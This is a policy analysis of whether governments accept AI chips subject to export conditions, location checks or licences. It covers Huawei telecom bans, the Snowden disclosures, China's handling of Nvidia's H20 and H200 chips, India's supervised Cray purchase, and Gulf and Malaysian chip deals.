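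Brazil's 2021 5G auction rules let operators use Huawei equipment in their commercial networks but required a separate, more secure network for the federal government, with conditions that in practice excluded the company. A government could similarly allow AI chips it distrusts in commercial use but keep them out of its own systems.

Huawei survived the American campaign. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, concludes that the United States definitely cannot kill the company. Countries that preferred Huawei therefore still had a supplier, though it had to find new chips.

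### China's own exclusions

China was shutting out Western equipment before most of these bans. *Sovereignty in the digital era* (2025) notes that China has used strict security laws and banned certain foreign chips and software from its information systems. Reuters reported in 2015 that the American network company Cisco had 60 products on a central government procurement list in 2012 and none by late 2014. The number of foreign brands on the list fell by a third in those two years, while local companies added many products. In May 2014 the government stopped its offices from buying computers with Windows 8.

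In May 2023 China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, because its products had failed a security review. The regulator gave no technical details. South Korean companies make similar memory, so Chinese buyers could switch quickly. Since 2025 China has also taken measures against Nvidia, whose chips are much harder to replace.

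Beijing has called the European restrictions discriminatory, which is hard to reconcile with its own record. Both sides have treated a supplier's nationality as a security risk, and China has used its market to punish others for doing so. Its purchases from Ericsson fell after Sweden's decision, though no one had published a finding against Ericsson's equipment. Nearly all these cases mix security with trade policy, and an American chip maker could lose Chinese orders for either reason.

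### What the Snowden disclosures cost American companies

In June 2013 American companies came under the kind of suspicion that Huawei later faced, and there was better evidence for it. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about PRISM, a programme that collected foreigners' data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other American internet companies. Later disclosures included photographs of NSA staff opening Cisco equipment bound for a foreign customer so they could plant surveillance devices inside.

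In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, forecast that American cloud providers would lose $21.5–35 billion over three years. An analyst at the research company Forrester thought the whole industry of hosted and outsourced computing could lose as much as $180 billion by 2016. Both forecasts depended on assumptions about how many foreign customers would leave. The foundation assumed that American providers would lose about a tenth of the foreign market for its low figure and a fifth for its high one.

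The observed losses were much smaller. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest in the world, rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. It could have grown even faster without the disclosures, but European customers did not leave in large numbers. According to Synergy Research Group, European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google took most of the rest.

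Governments reacted more strongly than companies did. Germany announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with the American operator Verizon for government networks and give the work to Deutsche Telekom. In December 2013, Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a $4.5 billion deal. A Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA's spying had ruined Boeing's chances, though the Swedish jet was also cheaper. Cisco reported in November 2013 that its orders had fallen by 18% in China, by a quarter in Brazil and by even more in Russia. Its chief executive thought the disclosures had played some part in China, but he did not consider the NSA the main cause across these countries.

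The customers who left had another supplier available, and what they moved usually mattered to national security. Private companies mostly stayed with services they found better or cheaper. This is consistent with the forecasts having been wrong, and it is a reason to doubt the American trade associations' warning that the mere perception of tracking would drive foreign customers away. It also suggests that Nvidia could keep most of its foreign revenue after a location mandate but still lose ministries and armies as customers. However, the disclosures were about data, and none showed the US government switching off a foreign customer's computers, so a licence or kill switch might provoke a stronger reaction than PRISM did.

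### Proof, home law and other sellers

The telecom bans show that a government does not need proof to exclude a supplier. In Europe, the nearest thing to proof was a confidential 2010 report, whose findings *de Volkskrant* published in April 2021. It concluded that Huawei staff had been able to listen to calls on the network of the Dutch operator KPN. Christie and colleagues say the report found that Huawei had eavesdropped, but it was about Huawei's ability to do so, and KPN said it had never seen evidence of abuse. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2020 that Huawei could secretly access networks through the interfaces meant for police wiretaps, but they did not publish the intelligence behind this claim.

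Governments relied instead on a legal argument. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and Chinese courts are unlikely to protect a company that refuses. Huawei's own honesty therefore hardly matters. This argument is stronger than most of the technical ones because it does not depend on finding a backdoor, which a supplier could add later through a software update.

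A foreign government could turn the same argument against the United States. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), the European proposal counts it as a risk if a third country could influence a supplier in ways that disrupt its service or put concealed vulnerabilities in its products. Unlike Chinese companies, American companies can challenge their government in independent courts. But if Congress required AI chips to have an operating licence, the power to disrupt the service would be in a published American law, and nobody would have to speculate about hidden orders. A location check would be much easier to defend under such a test.

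Suspicion led to a ban mainly where operators had other equipment to buy. Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung were already selling 5G equipment when Australia made its decision, and operators in many countries used at least one of them. Replacing Huawei could cost billions and delay a network by years, but no country had to go without 5G. Even so, the British government worried in January 2020 about having only two suppliers, and most governments that restricted Huawei gave operators several years to comply.

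The buyer in the earlier example refused American chips worth 100 a year only when the yearly risk of a cut-off was above about 13%, because the next best chips were worth only 60. If those had been worth 95, as Ericsson's equipment might be to an operator used to Huawei's, the buyer would have switched at any risk above 1.7% (the difference of 5 divided by the loss of 300). A vague suspicion is enough to convince a cautious official that the risk is 2%, but it takes much more to convince him that it is 13%.

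Long deadlines would help a government replace AI chips even more than they helped phone companies replace their equipment. Britain's operators had more than seven years to remove equipment that could have lasted longer, whereas many AI chips will be obsolete within about five. A government could therefore use its American chips until they were obsolete and then replace them with something else, but alternatives would be hard to find. Operators that gave up Huawei could buy from Finnish, Swedish or South Korean companies. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in the open market for AI chips, is also American and would have to follow the same export rules.

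## Can a large state replace American chips? China since 2025

China has tried harder than any other buyer to replace American AI chips. It has Huawei and about ten smaller chip designers, the money to support them, and a regulator that has publicly questioned whether Nvidia's chips can be tracked and shut down remotely. If fear of built-in mechanisms can push a large state into making its own chips, the effect should be visible in China. But that effect is hard to isolate, because China had two older reasons to make its own chips. The United States has refused to sell it the best American chips since 2022, and Beijing was subsidising a chip industry years before Congress considered location checks.

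### The H20 affair

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, its weakened chip for China. In a notice only a few sentences long, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry location tracking, and statements by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. It published no test results and identified no circuit, firmware or command that could track or stop an H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

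The summons came less than three months after Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and the notice cited the American debate as evidence. The claim about tracking had some basis, since a Chinese official could turn the experts' remarks to Reuters about technology already in Nvidia's chips into an accusation. But the chips would need new firmware to support a location check and were not yet reporting their location to anyone, and the bill was not law. The notice had much less evidence for its claim about remote shutdown, which the bill did not require.

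The timing suggests other motives too. Washington had blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia announced in mid-July that they would resume. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, then said on television that America was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Beijing raised its concern about two weeks after Nvidia's announcement, just after trade talks in Stockholm. The *Financial Times* later reported that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting and that the remarks had helped prompt the regulators' campaign.

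Chinese officials soon pressed companies to avoid other foreign chips as well as the H20, and for reasons beyond security. In August 2025, according to Bloomberg, officials discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China. Officials had apparently concluded that Chinese chips were now about as good as those Nvidia could legally sell there, which is a reason to buy Chinese chips even if Nvidia's are safe. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones.

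### The H200, approved and held back

In January 2026 the United States began to consider applications to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It put a 25% tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way from Taiwan, where they are made, to China. At the end of January, Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally allowed those three companies to buy more than 400,000 H200s.

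For months, hardly any of the American chips approved for China arrived. American licensing records list more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

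Beijing was loosening its own limits at about that time. On 9 July, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that it was set to allow limited purchases. Analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in China's AI industry but was still focused on self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under Chinese import licences granted case by case. Each company's American allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

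The trade then stopped again. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying only that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

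These figures are hard to reconcile. At roughly $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s, which is plausible if most of the ten approved companies received 10,000 each. But 600,000 chips would have cost about $15 billion. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales elsewhere or the Hong Kong figure is too high. Whatever the true number, the main obstacle by November seems to have been Beijing's import policy rather than Washington's licences.

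Fear of a backdoor alone does not easily explain this policy. Six months after questioning the H20, Beijing conditionally approved a more powerful Nvidia chip, though it had not announced that the company had satisfied the regulator. Sending Taiwanese-made chips through the United States also gave American agencies a chance to handle them, which should have been a concern because photographs had shown NSA staff opening Cisco boxes. Keeping most of the chips outside the mainland would protect Huawei from a competitor as well as protecting Chinese networks from hidden shutdowns.

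### How much China has replaced

The most detailed public figures on substitution come from the market research firm IDC, in reports that Reuters has seen. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 34% of the market and 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, up from more than 300,000. These shares imply a total of about 2 million. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%, so the five largest Chinese suppliers together had 47%.

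China received about 4 million accelerators in all of 2025, of which Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Chinese companies 1.65 million, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The market therefore seems not to have grown by number of chips, despite enormous demand. Nvidia's 44% fall implies that it shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025, so it lost roughly 530,000 units in a year. Huawei gained fewer than 272,000, which is at most about half of Nvidia's loss. But if the missing Nvidia chips were mostly H20s, which are slow, Huawei may have replaced a larger share of the lost computing power than of the lost chips.

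Other research firms give quite different shares. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (ABC News, 2026) reports figures from the brokerage Bernstein, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports figures from the Taipei research firm TrendForce.

| Firm | American or foreign share, 2025 | The same, 2026 | Chinese share, 2025 | The same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
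| IDC, accelerators shipped | Nvidia 55% | Nvidia 34% (first half) | Huawei 20% | Huawei 28% (first half) |
| Bernstein, AI chip market | Nvidia about 40% | Nvidia 8% (forecast) | Huawei about 40% | Huawei 50% (forecast) |
| TrendForce, AI server market | all foreign firms 34% | all foreign firms 21% (forecast) | all Chinese firms 66% | all Chinese firms 79% (forecast) |

All three show American companies losing market share, but they disagree widely about how much remains. This may partly be because counting chips gives cheap and expensive cards equal weight, unlike measuring sales. The forecasts also date from June, before the summer's H200 deliveries. TrendForce's Chinese total includes chips that internet companies design for their own use, which made up 20% of the market in 2025.

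### Nvidia's zero and IDC's 34%

Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and Nvidia said in an August 2026 filing that it was "effectively excluded" from China's market for data-centre computing. Yet IDC estimated that Nvidia had a third of all shipments. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, explains that Nvidia was describing its ability to compete and sell directly in China, whereas IDC was estimating what reached the market.

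The Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) that IDC did not say which products made up the 34%, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. If, as Kessler testified, only a very small quantity of H200s had arrived by mid-July, nearly all of Nvidia's 678,000 accelerators must have been other products. They could have been weaker cards that needed no American licence, older stock that distributors still held, or smuggled chips.

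If the 678,000 chips were in the class of the H20, which does about 15% as many calculations per second as an H200, they would have the computing power of only about 100,000 H200s. If a large part were smuggled B300s, Nvidia's real share of China's new computing power would be well above 34%. Huang's "zero" also serves Nvidia's interests, because it supports the argument he spent years making, that export controls were handing a $50 billion market to Huawei. The figure was probably close to the truth for legal sales of Nvidia's best data-centre chips in early 2026, but not for Chinese use of Nvidia hardware.

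Even a perfect count of shipments to China would leave out the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia seems to think this business is large. In November 2026 it told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Speed, memory and output

Industry analysts told the Associated Press in June 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 was roughly comparable to the H200 "by some measures". The specifications Huawei published in September 2025 show which ones.

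| Chip | Calculations per second (trillions, 8-bit) | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950, training version | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 960, due in 2027 | 2,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4,500 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

The Ascend 950 nearly matches the H200 in memory but does half as many calculations per second. It is more than three times as fast as the H20, which helps explain why Beijing could reject the H20. The Ascend 960 should match the H200's speed in 2027, about three years after Nvidia began shipping that chip. These are the makers' figures for ideal conditions. Real performance depends heavily on software, which Nvidia has been developing for many more years than Huawei.

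A chip cannot run at full speed if its memory supplies data too slowly. The United States restricted exports of fast memory to China in December 2024. Huawei has responded by developing its own, and it links large numbers of chips into clusters to make up for their slower parts, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). These clusters need more electricity and more chips to do the same work, and China has plenty of electricity but not enough chips.

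China's output of AI chips has grown much faster than American advocates of export controls expected. IDC counted 812,000 Huawei accelerators in 2025, four times the 200,000 a year that the Center for AI Safety gave as Huawei's capacity. The two numbers may not cover the same products, since IDC could be including older models and processors that Huawei had stockpiled from Taiwan. Growth may also be slowing. If Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025, it shipped at most about 510,000 in the second half, followed by 572,000 in the first half of 2026. An increase of 12%, or even 25%, every half year would not close China's shortage quickly, and Chinese factories still have to make these chips without ASML's most advanced machines.

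The shortage is worst for training the most capable models. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) describes a market split by type of work, with Nvidia still ahead in training. To train a large model, thousands of chips must exchange results constantly for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. Answering users' questions needs far fewer chips at a time, so a company can gradually move that work to Huawei's hardware. Analysts thought Beijing was letting in some H200s to ease this shortage of chips for training.

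### Buying the chips the regulator warned about

In October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 cards on order, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). These workstation cards comply with American export rules. Orders from all of China exceeded 6 million, but one source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027.

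The orders probably overstate what the companies want. Nvidia had told its partners that they might receive only 5–10% of what they asked for, and a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to order ten times what it needs. If so, the three companies might want 150,000 to 300,000 cards. They may not get those either, because Beijing requires approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to a report from Taiwan (劉, 2026, *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*). Still, companies would be unlikely to place such orders if they believed Nvidia could switch off their data centres.

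State bodies have also kept seeking Nvidia chips, including those that American law forbids them to buy. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, and reported in November 2026 that projects and equipment deals worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) depended on Nvidia's restricted H100, H200 and H800 chips. The customers included ventures backed by local governments, universities and regional computing centres. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that a national supercomputing centre under American sanctions also still obtains Nvidia products.

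The $3 billion includes buildings and power systems, and it combines finished installations with plans that may never be carried out, so it does not measure smuggling. One site in the north-western province of Gansu expected thousands of Nvidia chips by the end of the year, but Reuters could not tell whether they had arrived. The sum is also small compared with the orders for RTX cards. It matters because local governments were still backing projects designed around American chips a year after Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centres to use Chinese ones.

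This makes the fear of backdoors seem less urgent than the July 2025 notice suggested, at least among the people who run computing centres. The fear may still have been sincere. The regulator in Beijing is responsible for national security, while an official in Gansu needs to fill a data centre. Buyers can also take precautions, such as keeping the chips on an isolated network, and China's intelligence agencies may know more about Nvidia's chips than the regulator published.

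The purchases also don't show how the same buyers would treat a chip with a real mechanism. As far as anyone outside Nvidia knows, the H100 and H800 have no remote shutdown and need no licence to run, so their buyers were betting that a vague accusation was false. If chips needed an operating licence, that would be public knowledge. Chinese demand for smuggled chips might then collapse, but because unlicensed chips would be useless rather than because buyers had become more afraid.

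### Denial, industrial policy and fear

American export cutoffs may be enough by themselves to explain why China wants its own chips. In the earlier example, a buyer that risked losing only new deliveries and support, worth 100 to it, preferred American chips to the next best ones at any yearly risk below 40%. In October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025, Washington cut off chips that China had been buying. Three cutoffs in four calendar years amount to a risk of roughly 75% a year. At that rate, American chips would be worth only 25 to the buyer, against 60 for the alternative, even if no chip had ever contained a governance mechanism.

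Huawei's experience fits this explanation. The United States began restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking technology in 2019, and ABC News reports that Chinese companies have rushed to become self-sufficient since then. But denial cannot easily explain why Beijing kept out most H200s after January 2026, when the United States was prepared to sell them. Chinese officials may have expected Washington to reverse its policy again. They may also have feared that large imports of H200s would take away the customers Huawei needed in order to improve.

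That second reason is part of an industrial policy that began before any American controls on AI chips. China set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan, released in 2015, set goals for producing more chips at home. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. The policy has grown since. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centres in which 80% of the technology would be Chinese. The network would cost about $59 billion a year, which is roughly 0.3% of China's economic output but would be more than a tenth of Malaysia's.

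The best evidence against fear as the main cause is a Bloomberg report from September 2024 that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and steering them towards Huawei and Cambricon. The report came eight months before Cotton's bill and ten months before the summons. China's policy towards the chip was much the same in 2025, but the government then gave tracking and remote shutdown as a reason for the first time. The American bill seems to have given Beijing a new argument for an existing policy.

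Fear of hidden controls may still have persuaded officials who cared little about Huawei's sales, or made private companies readier to comply. Beijing also has more reason than most governments to take such controls seriously, because it refused Crypto AG's machines for decades and replaced Cisco's equipment in its own offices. But nothing in the public record shows that the American tracking proposals stopped a Chinese purchase that would otherwise have gone ahead.

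### How to isolate the fear of mechanisms

The regulator's July 2025 notice named only Nvidia, although the Chip Security Act would also cover AMD's advanced chips. A government worried about mechanisms that Congress might order should have treated both companies alike, which suggests that the regulator was targeting the market leader. But AMD had only about 4% of Chinese shipments in 2025 and may have been too small to bother with.

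A location law would allow a better test, because it would cover some Nvidia products and not others. Suppose that before the law Beijing approved 60% of requests to import each kind, and that afterwards it approved 30% for chips with the mechanism and 50% for chips without it. Approvals for chips without the mechanism fell by 10 points, for reasons unrelated to it. Approvals for chips with the mechanism fell by 30 points, so it might account for the other 20. The comparison would be far from perfect, because the covered chips would also be the most powerful ones, which Huawei most wants to replace, and Washington might change its own export rules at the same time.

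Chinese companies that rent chips abroad may provide evidence sooner. Foreign neoclouds now have to run Nvidia's location software, so a Chinese developer that rents from one in Singapore uses chips whose location an American company can check. If developers keep renting from these providers, location checks probably do not trouble them much. If they leave, the reason could be the software or Nvidia's limit on the providers' revenue from Chinese customers. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether providers far below the limit also lost Chinese customers.

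An offer of inspection would test the Chinese government's motives more directly. If Nvidia let Chinese engineers examine its firmware, or let a Chinese security processor check everything that entered and left the chip, a regulator who feared a backdoor would have less reason to restrict imports, while one who mainly wanted to protect Huawei would find another objection. China's alternative to the Trusted Platform Module suggests that Chinese control over the cryptography can make foreign equipment more acceptable. However, Washington would be unlikely to let Nvidia make such an offer for its best chips.

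## Will states without chips of their own accept conditions? The Gulf, Asia and Europe

Most states cannot do what China is doing, because they have no designer of leading AI chips and no factory that could make them. They have to choose among other countries' terms. India faced that choice in the 1980s when it wanted to buy a supercomputer, and its case is the closest precedent for selling powerful computers under continuing supervision.

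### A supercomputer under supervision

India wanted a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor machine from the American company Cray Research, chiefly to forecast the monsoon. The US government considered it too advanced to sell to a country that had close ties to the Soviet Union and had tested a nuclear device in 1974. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, India settled for a weaker system in October 1987, ending an embarrassing stalemate days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. Cray delivered a single-processor model to a weather-forecasting centre in New Delhi.

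India also had to let outsiders supervise the machine and keep it away from weapons work. The safeguards Washington wanted for such sales, and later wrote into its export rules, included guarding the computer room, approving each user and checking the usage logs every day. Because logs show what a computer is used for, the arrangement resembled workload attestation more than a location check, though people did the checking.

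At the same time India began to build its own supercomputer. In 1988 the government set up a research centre in Pune and gave it three years and about 300 million rupees, roughly the price of a Cray. In 1991 the centre unveiled the PARAM 8000, which linked dozens of small processors so that they could share a calculation. India had escaped its reliance on Cray by using processors that the British company Inmos was still willing to sell it.

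PARAM did American companies little harm. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that India, Russia and China had all developed high-performance computers, but that their capabilities were believed to be limited. American makers told GAO they had lost no sales to foreign competitors in the countries that Washington considered risky. Japan, Germany and Britain had export controls much like the American ones, so buyers could not easily get better terms elsewhere.

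India accepted intrusive conditions while looking for a way out of them. It probably built PARAM more because it was refused the stronger machine than because of the safeguards, since it set up the Pune centre before it had much experience of being supervised. Indian engineers would find it harder to do the same with AI, because the controls now apply to the chip itself.

Washington also struggled to check compliance with its own conditions. A second report with the same short title, GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), covered 390 computers exported in fiscal year 1998 that officials were supposed to visit. They had completed 104 visits, about 27%. All 104 were favourable, which meant only that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with its licence. Officials who could not keep up with 390 computers could hardly inspect tens of thousands of chips without some automatic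 check to help them decide which to visit.

### What the Gulf states agreed to

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy but no AI chips of their own. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE signed an agreement allowing it to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year from 2025 to 2027, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026). Middle East Eye reported that American companies would manage the sites receiving 400,000 of the chips, and that the other 100,000 would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser.

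American customers got the first licences under the deal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that these covered several billion dollars' worth of chips for Oracle and others. Microsoft had been shipping chips to the UAE since the Biden administration. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

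| Date | Recipient | Amount authorised | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | 21,500 A100 equivalents | Cybersecurity and national security conditions |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | 60,400 more A100 equivalents | "Updated and stringent" safeguards |
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |
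| November 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | The same |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42 and its unit Core42, eight American companies | No set limit | An approved list, with an expiry date for G42 and Core42 |

The A100 is an old chip and the GB300 is much faster, so Microsoft's licences covered less computing power than it appears from the numbers. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of its planned share for one year. The UAE wants five gigawatts of data centres. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips, so G42's approval would have filled about 7% of one.

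The Commerce Department did not publish the security and reporting requirements in its announcement, saying only that it was discussing them with the two companies. The Middle East Institute urged it to make them public so that other buyers would know what to expect. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how much the Gulf states gave up. The UAE's ambassador in Washington seemed comfortable with the decision, which he called another milestone in a trusted partnership (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

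In July 2026 BIS relaxed its controls much further for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows advanced AI chips to go without a licence to UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, and to G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, with their subsidiaries. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence. The rule does not require the chips to have built-in governance mechanisms. BIS instead relies on the list of approved recipients, an export control officer in the UAE, and its ordinary bans on dangerous uses and users.

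G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it without a new application, they must "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Changing a company's nationality seems a bigger concession than letting a server in Dubai measure the delay to a chip, though G42 may be able to satisfy the condition by setting up a new holding company.

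Other states may not get the same treatment. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia is not in the UAE's new group of favoured countries, and that the UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes. BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to another investment, the secret purchase of 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company by "the UAE royal behind G42". Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, had already rejected suggestions of impropriety, saying that Washington wanted to export the chips anyway. Morgan Lewis nonetheless expects the rule to become the template for other Gulf states.

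### G42's offer to be watched

G42 is the clearest example of a buyer volunteering for something like location verification. On 23 February 2026 it announced that it intended to give continuous, verifiable information about where its American chips were, who controlled them and what they were doing. It would provide this through a "common operating picture", apparently a display shared by the company and the authorities. It also planned to track the use of its computing clusters cryptographically, down to individual "tokens", but did not explain whether these were the units of text that AI models process or some kind of digital certificate. Either form of tracking would go well beyond a location check, towards attestation of workloads.

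Helberg told Congress the next day that this could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was improperly using G42's clusters. According to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026), he called it a pilot for a possible model "on a voluntary basis". G42, which Washington once suspected of links to China, was offering more information than the Chip Security Act would require. The Act's supporters had not found a foreign buyer who said anything as helpful to their case.

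But the offer was a statement of intent. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, at a joint meeting a month later, American officials acknowledged that G42's secure computing environment was operating, while G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. The secure environment is more ordinary. It uses locked rooms, screened staff, logs and separate networks, and is based partly on an American government security standard. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, which carries a G42 press release, describes it as approved under BIS guidelines. In July, G42 got licence-free access without any published requirement to finish the tracking system.

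G42 would also run the system in its own data centres. If relations soured, it could presumably switch off the reports, much as Iran took down the nuclear inspectors' cameras, and keep using the chips. The UAE has shown that a state without chips will agree to be monitored, perhaps closely, in exchange for a large supply, but not that it will accept a mechanism it cannot remove, let alone one that can stop the chips.

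### Malaysia's two answers

Malaysia has tried to police chip exports itself. In July 2025, under pressure over smuggling, its trade ministry began requiring a permit, and at least 30 days' notice, from anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of American origin. The rule left enforcement to Malaysia and gave Washington no information about chips that stayed in the country. It also depended on exporters applying for permits, or on customs officers catching those who didn't.

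Two months earlier, in May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Washington objected, and her office withdrew the remarks within a day. The trade ministry described the project as a private company's. Malaysian data centres were buying far more chips from Nvidia, and Huawei had few to spare. The episode suggests that Malaysia would like a second supplier but will not risk its supply from Nvidia to get one.

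On 16 November 2026 BIS, citing the risk of diversion, required licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which suggests that it thought the permit rule had not been enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sales. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China.

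"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832. A data centre would exceed the limit by renting about 760 H200s to Chinese customers. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

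Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with US AI chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The data-centre industry had attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, so he had a large industry to protect. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry was investigating alleged re-exports and would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the US had explained the requirements.

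By 1 December, Malaysia's Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). American companies are exempt from the new licences, so he accepted the part that burdens Malaysia least. His rejection of the other limits is weaker than it sounds, because he cannot make Nvidia ship chips to the Chinese investors he welcomes.

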